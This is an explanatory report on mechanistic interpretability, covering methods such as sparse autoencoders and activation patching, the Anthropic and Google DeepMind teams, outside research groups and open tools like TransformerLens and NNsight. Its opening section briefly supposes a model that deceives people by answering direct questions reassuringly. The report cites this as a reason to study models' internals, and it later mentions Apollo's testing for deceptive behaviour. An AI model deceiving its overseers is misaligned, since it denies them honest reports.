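# What outside interpretability researchers have added alongside the large teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

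## The lab teams, the outside groups and the methods they share

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. These models are neural networks, whose procedures engineers do not write by hand. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and the people who ran the training usually cannot say how it reaches a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the more demanding part of the field because it seeks the actual computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that a person understands a network's decisions when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

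Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. A deceptive model might answer every direct question reassuringly, so researchers would like to find the deception inside it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that asking a model whether it deceives people is a little like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer may have some use but nobody should rely on it.

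Chris Olah was among the first to pursue mechanistic interpretability systematically, at Google and then at OpenAI. When he, Amodei and others founded Anthropic in 2021, they made it a central part of the company's research. Google DeepMind also built an interpretability team. Staff at these two companies ("the labs" below) can study their own unreleased models, with more computing power than most universities can afford. Academics, non-profits, start-ups and independent researchers work on the same questions, mostly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The labs and the outside groups largely share their methods.

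### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Training sets the model's parameters, which are numbers that then stay fixed. An activation is the list of numbers, often thousands long, that the model computes for each token at each layer, and it changes with the prompt. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that researchers can see every one of these numbers. Researchers do not know what the numbers mean, but they are still better placed than neuroscientists, who cannot rerun a human brain under identical conditions with one neuron changed.

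The oldest approach is to take one neuron, a single entry in such a list, and look for the inputs that make its value large. Between 2014 and 2020 this worked fairly well on image models. Researchers found car-detecting neurons that took input from wheel-detecting neurons and responded when the wheels sat below the car. In language models, Anthropic's researchers found some neurons that were as easy to interpret, but the great majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

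The leading explanation is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. A toy case with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a layer has room for two numbers per token and the model needs three concepts: France, baseball and legal language. Give each concept a direction, evenly spaced like 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face:

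- France: (1, 0)
- baseball: (−0.5, 0.87)
- legal language: (−0.5, −0.87)

A token about France, at strength 2, has the activation (2, 0). Multiplying the activation by a concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives that concept's score. The scores are 2 for France, −1 for baseball and −1 for legal language. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only France. Two numbers can therefore represent three concepts, but the first number changes whichever concept is present, so anyone who studies the first neuron alone sees it respond to all three.

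A feature is a direction that seems to stand for one concept. This picture relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that concepts combine by addition and that a longer arrow means the concept is more strongly present. Sharkey and colleagues accept the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way. They cite studies that refute the strong form, that all concepts do, for some models. They also leave open whether superposition is a true account of networks or only a useful one.

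### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To build one for legal language, researchers collect activations from passages that contain it and passages that do not, then fit one weight per activation entry so that the weighted sum is high for legal passages and low for the rest. Running the probe on a new activation takes almost no compute. But a probe picks up correlation, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, and the model may not use what the probe finds. If every legal passage in the sample is long, the probe may be measuring length.

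Steering changes a model's activations as it runs. Researchers add a multiple of a direction *v* to the activation *x*, so that later layers receive *x* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. The best-known case is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model in which the company amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

In activation patching, or simply patching, researchers replace an activation to see what changes. In an example Nanda gave Wiblin, they want to find where a model stores facts about athletes. They ask the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and save the activations. They then ask about Babe Ruth and, at one chosen place in the network, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the Jordan run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part of the network carries the relevant knowledge.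 If nothing changes, they try another part. Because patching is a controlled experiment, people trust it more than a probe for claims about cause.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a concept that somebody has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate features without that choice. It is a small network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder, which researchers train on a very large sample of activations from the model under study. For an activation *x* it computes:

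- encoder: *f* = ReLU(*E*·*x* + *b*)
- decoder: *x̂* = *D*·*f* + *c*
- loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

Here *f* is a list of strengths, one for each entry in a dictionary of *n* candidate features, and *n* is usually much larger than the number of entries in *x*. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one dictionary entry, *b* and *c* are constant offsets, and *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of *x*. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce the loss, which combines the squared reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty on the strengths. λ sets their relative weight. Designers normally hold the columns of *D* at length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with huge directions. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest strengths.

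For the same two-number layer, suppose the dictionary has three entries, along the directions for France, baseball and legal language. The encoder uses the same directions, the offsets are zero and λ is 0.2. For the France token, (2, 0), the encoder produces 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), so the error is zero. The penalty is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the loss is 0.4.

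Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would rebuild the activation just as exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but their penalty is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. The penalty therefore leads the SAE to represent the activation as "this is about France" rather than as a mixture of all three directions. It also makes the strengths tend to come out a little too low, which researchers call shrinkage. Here, a France strength of 1.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.38, for a loss of 0.39, slightly lower than the loss for the correct answer.

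A token with France at strength 2 and baseball at strength 1 has the activation (1.5, 0.87). The encoder scores France at 1.5 and baseball at 0, because the two directions interfere, and the decoder returns (1.5, 0). The SAE's reconstruction therefore omits baseball and has a squared error of about 0.75.

Real SAEs leave errors too, and researchers measure their effect by replacing the model's activations with the rebuilt ones. When OpenAI's researchers did this to GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Sharkey and colleagues cite this result as one reason to doubt that SAEs capture everything that matters. They also cite evidence that the errors are partly predictable and so may contain real structure.

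To read a dictionary, researchers collect the passages that activate each entry most strongly, and often have another AI model write a label. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, including one that Amodei describes as "genres of music that express discontent". He suspects that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more. Many researchers call the entries latents, which leaves open whether each is a real feature. One reason for caution is that in a larger dictionary, a single entry for cats can split into separate entries for Siamese, Persian and other breeds. Another is that an entry for words that begin with "e" can fail to activate on "elephant" because the entry for elephants activates instead.

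An SAE describes what a layer represents, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation, because researchers train it to take a layer's input and reproduce that layer's output through a sparse set of features. The features of a cross-layer transcoder also help reproduce the outputs of all later layers. Researchers can substitute transcoders for the original layers and draw an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt that shows which features influenced which others and the final answer. This process is called circuit tracing. Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin.

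### The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

According to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), the Interpretability team had 18 members on 13 June 2024, with the largest group in San Francisco and others in Boston, New York, Seattle and London. The company was "growing quickly" and wanted at least five more senior engineers and two managers. It needed engineers because its early papers had taken little engineering but its later research took much more. The SAE work it published in October 2023, on a one-layer model, already involved 100 terabytes of training data.

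The figures after that are guesses. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed Anthropic under interpretability with 40 full-time staff. He based his estimates on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the final numbers intuitive guesses. He gave each organisation only one heading, so the 40 may include people who do other safety research. One reader was surprised that the lab figures were so low, and McAleese agreed that he might have undercounted. A later Anthropic recruiting notice, *Research Manager, Interpretability*, still called the team "fast-growing" but gave no number. Anthropic as a whole has grown about tenfold, from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to around 3,000 in Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart that the news site The Information updated in May 2026. Company-wide growth doesn't show how much one research team has grown,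 and no reliable headcount of the interpretability staff exists for 2026.

There is no reliable headcount for Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers at any date. McAleese's figure of 30 covers the whole safety team, of which interpretability is one part, and a commenter thought the true number was above 40. Been Kim also leads an interpretability group there, separate from Nanda's. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team is probably smaller than Anthropic's, since it is only part of a safety staff that McAleese guessed to be smaller.

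Both teams have also changed their focus. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on 1 December 2025, Nanda (2025) said that his Google DeepMind team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. It now prefers safety-relevant problems that researchers can test on today's models, and it tries simple methods first. Anthropic describes a similar shift on its team page, from mapping internal mechanisms to applying its methods to real models.

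### The groups outside

The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a partial picture of who worked in the field in January 2025. Of the 29 authors, three were at Anthropic, one of whom did his share before he joined, and two were at Google DeepMind. The other 24 came from seventeen institutions, including MIT, Northeastern, Harvard, Tel Aviv and Melbourne universities and several non-profits and start-ups. The picture is partial because Apollo Research, which wrote the synthesis on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, supplied six of the authors. Nobody on the list was then at OpenAI or at a Chinese institution.

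Lab staff are also a minority by headcount. McAleese lists nine interpretability groups besides Anthropic, and his guesses add up to 82 people, about twice his figure for Anthropic. This sum leaves out most university groups, as well as EleutherAI and Apollo, which he lists under other headings. Nanda told Wiblin that the field had grown to a couple of hundred people. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates 50 to 100 full-time staff on sparse dictionary methods, 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability and 10 to 30 on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. These ranges include both lab and outside staff, and some names appear under more than one heading, so adding them would not give a reliable total.

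**EleutherAI** began in 2020 as an online collective of volunteers and later became a non-profit. It trains language models and releases them openly. McAleese estimated that it had five full-time staff.

**Apollo Research**, in London, started in 2023 and mainly tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour. It also ran an interpretability group, where Lee Sharkey, the review's lead author, worked.

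**Goodfire** is a San Francisco company that started in 2024 to build products based on interpretability. With 29 people, it was the largest of McAleese's nine groups. Amodei writes that Anthropic invests in interpretability start-ups.

**Decode Research** also started in 2024 and had about two staff. It runs Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse the features of many models and see the text that activates each feature.

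**David Bau's group** at Northeastern University in Boston, with about twelve members, became known for editing facts inside models. The group edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave train directions to match. Later work showed that the edit overrode the old fact without removing it. The group also leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded service that hosts large open-weight models so that researchers can read and change the models' activations remotely.

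Other universities have smaller or more specialised groups. At Stanford, Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard work with Atticus Geiger on causal abstraction. Max Tegmark's group at MIT and Martin Wattenberg's at Harvard study the geometry of models' internal representations, among other topics. Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University examines how information moves through a model when it recalls a fact. OpenMOSS, at Fudan University in Shanghai, trains SAEs on open-weight models and releases them. Daniel Murfet in Melbourne works with Timaeus, a non-profit with about eight staff, on how structure forms in models during training.

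**MATS**, a mentoring programme that began in 2021, pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, some of whom work at the labs. A paper by a MATS scholar under a lab mentor is therefore hard to classify as either lab or outside work. Nanda has had about 50 scholars, according to his MATS mentor page, *Neel Nanda*, and Wiblin reports that seven of the junior researchers Nanda has mentored now work at major AI companies.

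### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

The dates of Anthropic's papers up to early 2024 come from the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team's publication page. The documented growth of a lab team is at Anthropic, where estimates rise from 18 people in mid-2024 to about 40 in 2025. Most of the outside groups above already existed by then.

| Date | Lab teams | Outside groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Olah's Circuits thread on image models starts in the online journal Distill, in March | EleutherAI starts |
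| 2021 | Anthropic starts; its first paper on language-model circuits appears in December | MATS starts |
| 2022 | Anthropic publishes *Toy Models of Superposition* in September | McAleese dates the Bau and Tegmark groups from this year |
| 2023 | Anthropic trains an SAE on a one-layer model, published in October | Apollo Research and Timaeus start |
| 2024 | Anthropic publishes its Claude 3 Sonnet features in May; the team has 18 members in June | Goodfire and Decode Research start |
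| 2025 | Anthropic traces circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku; McAleese guesses 40 staff there; Nanda announces his team's pivot in December | Apollo leads the *Open Problems* review, in January |
| 2026 | Anthropic publishes natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words, and the Jacobian lens, which reads from an activation the words a model is disposed to say later; Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), in June, include SAE work from its fellowship programme; no team headcount is public | Goodfire, Neuronpedia and the university groups continue alongside the labs |

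## What counts as outside, and what counts as added

People, money and software move between the lab teams and the outside groups. Neel Nanda worked on interpretability at Anthropic, then independently, and then at Google DeepMind. Tom McGrath co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team and is now chief scientist at Goodfire. What outsiders have added therefore depends on who counts as an outsider and what counts as an addition.

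### Employer, money and models

A researcher can be outside a lab in who employs them, who pays for the work, and whose models and tools they use. Researchers are often outside in some of these respects but not others. Michael Hanna was at the University of Amsterdam when he co-wrote circuit-tracer, a library for drawing attribution graphs, but he did the work in an Anthropic programme and tried it on Google's Gemma 2.

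A frontier lab is a company that trains the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Below, work is *outside* if none of the people responsible for it were on a frontier lab's staff, or in a programme run by one, when they did it. It is *lab* work if all of them were on staff. Everything else is *mixed*, including papers that a lab employee supervised.

This report classifies research as lab or outside work mainly by the researcher's employer, because an employer normally decides what its staff work on and what they may publish. The classification depends on when the work was done, so Nanda's research counts as lab work while he was at Anthropic, outside work after he left, and lab work again at Google DeepMind.

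Work is mixed when a lab runs a programme that pays people's living costs, funds their computing and matches their projects to its own priorities. Lab money alone doesn't make work mixed, since a grant that covers part of the costs can leave the researcher free to choose the question.

Excluding researchers who use a company's models would leave hardly any outsiders. Nearly all the models on Neuronpedia come from companies such as Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The exceptions are EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo. The labs' own projects also depend on outside software. For example, circuit-tracer runs on TransformerLens by default. Which model a researcher studies matters more for the questions they can answer than for whether they count as an outsider. Anyone with a suitable computer can test a claim about Gemma 2, but testing a claim about the internals of Claude 3.5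 Haiku requires Anthropic's cooperation.

### The mixed cases

| Case | Researchers | Money | Models and tools | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, 2022 | Nanda, then independent | Its documentation names no funder | Open models; design based on an Anthropic tool | Outside |
| circuit-tracer, 2025 | Two Anthropic fellows and two Anthropic staff | Anthropic | Open models; TransformerLens; some Google DeepMind transcoders | Mixed |
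| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin and Decode Research | Several funders, including Anthropic | Open models; releases by labs and outsiders | Outside |
| Goodfire's own research | Goodfire staff | Investors, including Anthropic | Open models such as Llama 3.3 | Outside |
| Goodfire's work at OpenAI, 2026 | Goodfire staff | Unclear | OpenAI's internal models | Mixed |
| MATS papers with a lab mentor | Scholars, supervised by lab staff | Stipend and housing through MATS | Mostly open models | Mixed |
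| Joint circuits report, August 2025 | Staff of five organisations, two of them labs | No single payer | GPT-2, Llama, Gemma | Mixed, but partly separable |

TransformerLens is the clearest of these cases. Nanda writes in its documentation that he built it because, after leaving Anthropic, he found very little public software for examining a model's internals. He was still doing independent research when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2023). But he credits Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah built at Anthropic, as the inspiration for the library's core features. TransformerLens still counts as outside work even though Nanda later joined Google DeepMind, and other people now maintain it.

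Circuit-tracer came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. When the program launched, Anthropic wrote that fellows would not officially be its employees but would work full-time with its researchers. For the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offers $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per fellow over four months. Projects must fit Anthropic's research priorities, and over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer. Affiliations on papers are a poor guide to who was a fellow. The *circuit-tracer* paper (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) lists Hanna under his university and Mateusz Piotrowski under Anthropic, although both were fellows.

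Neuronpedia's home page lists Anthropic as a supporter, alongside Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and others, but doesn't give amounts. The site prominently features Anthropic's releases. It also hosts AxBench, a Stanford project that found simple baselines better than SAEs at steering. Hosting it is modest evidence that the funding doesn't decide what the site shows.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million Series A, which Menlo Ventures describes as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). Anthropic put in $1 million, or 2% of the round, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, citing The Information, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Some of Goodfire's earlier seed money came from a fund that Menlo runs with Anthropic. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning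 From, and Designing AI* doesn't name Anthropic among the investors in the company's next round, of $150 million, though the list ends with "and others".

MATS is not a lab programme, and its scholars are not lab staff. But Nanda, who heads a lab team, supervises many scholars who have never done research before, so he probably has a large influence on their choice of question and method. "Mixed" is the safer label for the papers they write with him, even when he is the only author from a lab.

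The joint report is *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. Its 18 authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research. Some parts can be credited separately, because most sections list their own authors and two technical appendices name the organisation that did the work. For example, Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen wrote the part on what attribution graphs had shown so far. But the transcoder experiments, the largest part, list contributors from several organisations without attributing individual results to them.

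### Four ways to add

Added value is the difference between what exists now and what would exist if the labs had carried on and the outsiders had not done the work. Outsiders can make such a difference in four ways:

- They do work that the labs would not have done.
- They do work sooner than the labs would have.
- They check a result in which they have no stake.
- They make work usable by people without access to a lab.

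The first two differ only in the length of the delay. Suppose outsiders release a tool in March 2025 and the labs would otherwise have released an equivalent in June 2026, so the gain is 15 months. If the labs would never have released one, the gain has no end date, and the work belongs in the first category.

Showing that the labs would not have done something requires evidence that they had the means and opportunity and still did not do it. The case of TransformerLens comes close to meeting this standard. Anthropic had publicly described Garcon, its internal interpretability tool, in 2021, yet in 2022 Nanda still found hardly any public software of that kind. That suggests Anthropic was in no hurry to release an equivalent.

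Someone else might have built a public library like TransformerLens if Nanda had done something else. Hanna and colleagues also cite NNsight and Pyvene, libraries from university groups that give similar access to models. Both came later, and their developers may have learned from TransformerLens. Outsiders as a group therefore probably added public tools that the labs would not have supplied soon, while Nanda may mainly have made such tools available earlier. A numerical estimate of one researcher's contribution has to compare what happened with what would have happened without that researcher, which gives a smaller contribution than removing all outsiders would.

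To show that a project made work available sooner, we would need to know when the work would have appeared without it, which we can't observe. The best substitute is evidence from a parallel project. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody had published an implementation of Anthropic's circuit-tracing algorithm when the fellows began circuit-tracer, but EleutherAI released one, called Attribute, at about the same time. Lindsey and colleagues describe Attribute as independent work, and Goodfire built a third version for internal use. If the fellows had dropped their project, the public would probably have had a working version soon anyway. EleutherAI also deserves less credit for the same reason, because circuit-tracer would have existed without Attribute.

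These projects were independent of one another, but they all relied on the algorithm Anthropic had published. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, writes that the company also spent significant time helping other groups implement it properly. The three versions show that outsiders could rebuild the method quickly, but they give little evidence of when outsiders would have invented it.

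A check is worth more when the person doing it gains nothing from either outcome. Readers judging a check need to know who benefits if the result holds, who chose the test, what the checkers could see and whether they could publish unfavorable results. Hanna and colleagues repeated Anthropic's Dallas example on Gemma 2 and again found features for Texas. When they suppressed these and strengthened California features, the model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Two of the four authors, Jack Lindsey and Ameisen, had also worked on the original research, so this isn't a disinterested check, but it is good evidence that the method works on another company's model.

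Outsiders can have stakes of their own. Goodfire sells interpretability and would suffer if the method proved useless, whoever its investors were. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that researchers from Goodfire, Apollo Research and two other groups that evaluate AI models, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. A few months earlier OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The talks ended without a deal, and according to IT之家 Goodfire's managers thought they could gain more by staying independent and selling to several AI developers. Goodfire therefore has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Goodfire's findings from the assessments are mainly for OpenAI's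 own researchers, as ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although it will also publish some.

Apollo has stronger terms. According to its announcement, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can report what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

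Critics object to the limits on access. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the Apollo team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the reporters that such conversations help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards for such work exist yet. Apollo has the right to publish bad news, but OpenAI keeps considerable influence over the evidence Apollo sees.

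Usability is easier to demonstrate because people already use the tools. But releasing a tool is not enough if few people can run it. Lindsey and colleagues report that storing the activations for a billion tokens, from every layer of a small Llama model, takes over 130 terabytes. A student who can download a finished transcoder avoids that step. Lindsey and colleagues also count over 7,000 attribution graphs made on Neuronpedia by August 2025, by people who needed no computing equipment of their own. That figure doesn't show how many of the users worked at labs, or whether they learned anything. A finding by someone who could not have reached it without these tools would be better evidence.

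### Output and the missing comparison

Counts of papers, citations and downloads measure activity rather than what the work added. Anthropic reports that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, which shows that the programme keeps people productive, but similar papers might have appeared without it. A much-cited paper adds little if a lab was about to publish the same result, and replications can add a good deal without being cited if they stop a team from building on a mistake.

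Such cases are hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened over the past few years without the outsiders. Researchers can't rely on what the labs left undone either, because the labs adjust to what outsiders do. For the joint report of August 2025, four teams divided up the work on eleven types of transcoder, partly to avoid duplication. If a lab team didn't train one of those types, it may be because another group had agreed to. Lin writes that a single team would surely have been slower. He is probably right, but he helped write the report and runs the site that published it.

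Career choices raise the same problem. If Nanda had stayed at Anthropic, he might have spent 2022 improving Garcon for his colleagues, and the public would have waited longer for a similar library. But he might also have done research there that never got done. A fellow who turns down a job offer from Anthropic adds to the outside community but takes something from the lab team, so counting only the outside work overstates the gain to the field.

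Several kinds of evidence can narrow the uncertainty. Parallel projects put a rough limit on how much time anyone saved. Plans a lab announced before an outsider's release indicate what it already intended to do, and the delay before it released comparable tools suggests its usual pace. Lab staff can also say which outside results changed their work, although they may be generous to collaborators or reluctant to admit a critic was right.

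## Free software for looking inside models

Interpretability software must load a model, save any activation, change an activation while the model is running, and compare the result with an unchanged run. Software that only runs a language model returns a score for each possible next token and discards the activations. The lab teams have internal tools for interpretability, while outside researchers mostly use free libraries.

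Most open-weight models run on PyTorch, a general library for neural networks. PyTorch lets a programmer attach a function called a hook to any part of a network to read or overwrite the numbers passing through it. But model families name and arrange their parts differently, so hooks written for GPT-2 fail on Llama, and a hook left in place by mistake keeps affecting later runs. Interpretability libraries handle these differences and remove hooks when they are no longer needed.

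### A patching experiment, step by step

A competent model continues the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". To find where in the network the information that decides this answer is located, a researcher needs a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The state containing Oakland has its capital in", which leads to "Sacramento". Both prompts should split into the same number of tokens, so that every position in one matches a position in the other.

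1. She runs the Oakland prompt and caches the activations, meaning that the software stores one list of numbers for each token at each layer.
2. She runs the Dallas prompt unchanged and records the model's scores for "Austin" and "Sacramento" as the next token. Her measure is the Austin score minus the Sacramento score. Suppose it is 5 for the Dallas prompt and −4 for the Oakland prompt.
3. She runs the Dallas prompt again. At one chosen layer and token, the software overwrites the activation with the one from the Oakland run, and all later layers compute from the replacement.
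4. She records the measure again and calculates the effect of the patch as (5 − patched value) / (5 − (−4)). An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that the model now answers as it did for Oakland.
5. She repeats steps 3 and 4 for every layer and token. With 8 tokens and 26 layers, that makes 208 runs.

Some invented results show how to read the output:

| Layer | Token patched | Austin minus Sacramento | Effect |
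|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "containing" | 5.0 | 0 |
| 3 | "Dallas" | −3.5 | 0.94 |
| 18 | "Dallas" | 4.6 | 0.04 |
| 18 | "in" | −2.2 | 0.80 |

The effect at "containing" has to be zero, because these models compute each activation only from the current and earlier tokens, and the two prompts are identical up to the city. Any other value means there is a bug in the code. The large effect at layer 3 isn't very informative either, because so early in the network the activation at "Dallas" mostly identifies the city, and replacing it is almost the same as typing "Oakland". The results at layer 18 are more useful because they show that the information that decides the answer has by then moved from the city to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Patching the layers in between would show at which layers it moves.

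The experiment can't show whether the patched activation carried "Oakland", "California" or "Sacramento", since each would change the answer in the same way. Hanna and his co-authors suppressed Texas features and strengthened California ones on the Dallas example, so they could be more specific about the intermediate step.

One pair of prompts is also weak evidence, so researchers usually patch many pairs at once. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) timed four outside libraries on a batch of 32 prompts. Each library took about a third of a second per patching run on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, so all 208 runs would take little more than a minute.

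### TransformerLens

With TransformerLens, the first step of the experiment takes a single command, `run_with_cache`, which returns the model's output and all its stored activations. The user then passes the library a short function to do the overwriting. Nanda writes in the TransformerLens README, the project's introductory page, that many important problems need only a small model in a Colab notebook, which opens in a web browser and runs on Google's computers. A student could therefore do experiments without a laboratory's hardware. ARENA, a free course by Callum McDougall, teaches interpretability through exercises that use TransformerLens.

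Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain TransformerLens. The number of models given in its README rose from "50+" in an older version to more than 9,000 in the June 2026 version. These belong to a little over 50 architecture families, so most are different sizes or retrained versions of the same designs.

The large increase came with a change in how TransformerLens handles model weights. Earlier versions converted each model's weights into a standard form, which is probably why TransformerLens took about three times as long as the other libraries to load a model in the timing tests. By default, version 3 keeps the weights in the form supplied by Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. Activations for the same model can differ between version 3 and earlier versions, so anyone repeating an older experiment has to switch on a compatibility mode to get matching numbers.

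Garcon, the Anthropic tool that inspired TransformerLens, let Anthropic's staff inspect large models running on a remote cluster. TransformerLens could not do this because it runs on whatever computer the researcher has.

### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

David Bau's group built a public alternative for large models, made up of the NNsight library and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs the models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a model with 530 billion parameters, which needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. Just loading it would take 13 high-end GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

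The group also examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much better open models had become available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think that engineering barriers explain part of this gap. Nanda's advice suggests another reason, that many researchers can answer their questions with small models. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it ends too early to show whether NDIF has changed which models people study.

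A researcher using NNsight writes an experiment in ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block. Before running anything, NNsight records the operations in an "intervention graph", which describes each operation and where it connects to the model's computation. With `remote=True`, the library sends this graph to NDIF, which runs the model, carries out the operations at the right points, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

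An example on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, runs a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Great Wall together and saves an activation from each. The Dallas experiment could similarly use one request to run both prompts, copy the Oakland activation into the Dallas run on the server, and compute Austin minus Sacramento there. The researcher would receive one number, and the activations would never cross the internet. Petals, an earlier system in which volunteers each host part of a model, has to send the activation to the user's computer and back for this kind of edit. In the group's own tests, Petals was much slower than NDIF at patching but about as fast at simply running a model.

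NDIF also lets several researchers share one loaded copy of a model, because each person's edits affect only their own run. Garcon, as Anthropic described it in 2021, let users run arbitrary code inside the model, so each user needed a separate copy. NDIF improved on the published Garcon design in this respect, although Anthropic may have replaced Garcon since.

In the group's tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, patching through NDIF was faster than patching on a local high-performance machine for models with at least 3 billion parameters. The group also ran a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF describes the service as free for research, and the US National Science Foundation pays for it. Researchers can use it only on open-weight models, and the providers of some of those models must first approve each user. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same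 design for models like GPT-4 and Claude without giving away the weights, and encourage companies to do so.

### SAELens

SAELens is a library for training SAEs, loading trained ones and studying their features. PyPI's *SAE Lens* page lists Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers. According to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), the library belonged to Decode Research by January 2026, and Chanin was its active developer. The developers of TransformerLens removed its SAE functions in version 2 and moved that work to SAELens.

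Because many SAEs now work with one library, a researcher can compare designs from different groups without writing new code for each. Judging which design is better is harder, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. In 2026, Chanin added SynthSAEBench, a set of 16,000 artificial features, to help with this. The tester knows what these features are and can count how many an SAE recovers. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports results for five designs. A good score is only indirect evidence of how well a design works on real language models, because Chanin had to choose how the artificial features imitate real ones.

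### Neuronpedia and interp-engine

On Neuronpedia, researchers can browse features, test them on their own prompts, use them to steer a model, and draw attribution graphs, all with little or no code. According to Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, the site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, with data and code from a team at OpenAI. It was at first partly a game, whose players wrote over 10,000 explanations of neurons. Half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin decided that the game served only one narrow research question, and in early 2024 he and Bloom turned the site into a platform for researchers. In March 2024 the site added an API that lets other programs use its functions.

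Lin made Neuronpedia's code public on 31 March 2025, after his team had put most other changes on hold for two months. The release included more than 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models, with over 60 million features and 50 million explanations. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own models and SAEs. Lin released the code partly because collaborations depended on his small team's engineering time, and he hoped outside researchers would write more of the code themselves. By October 2026 Neuronpedia listed nearly 40 models.

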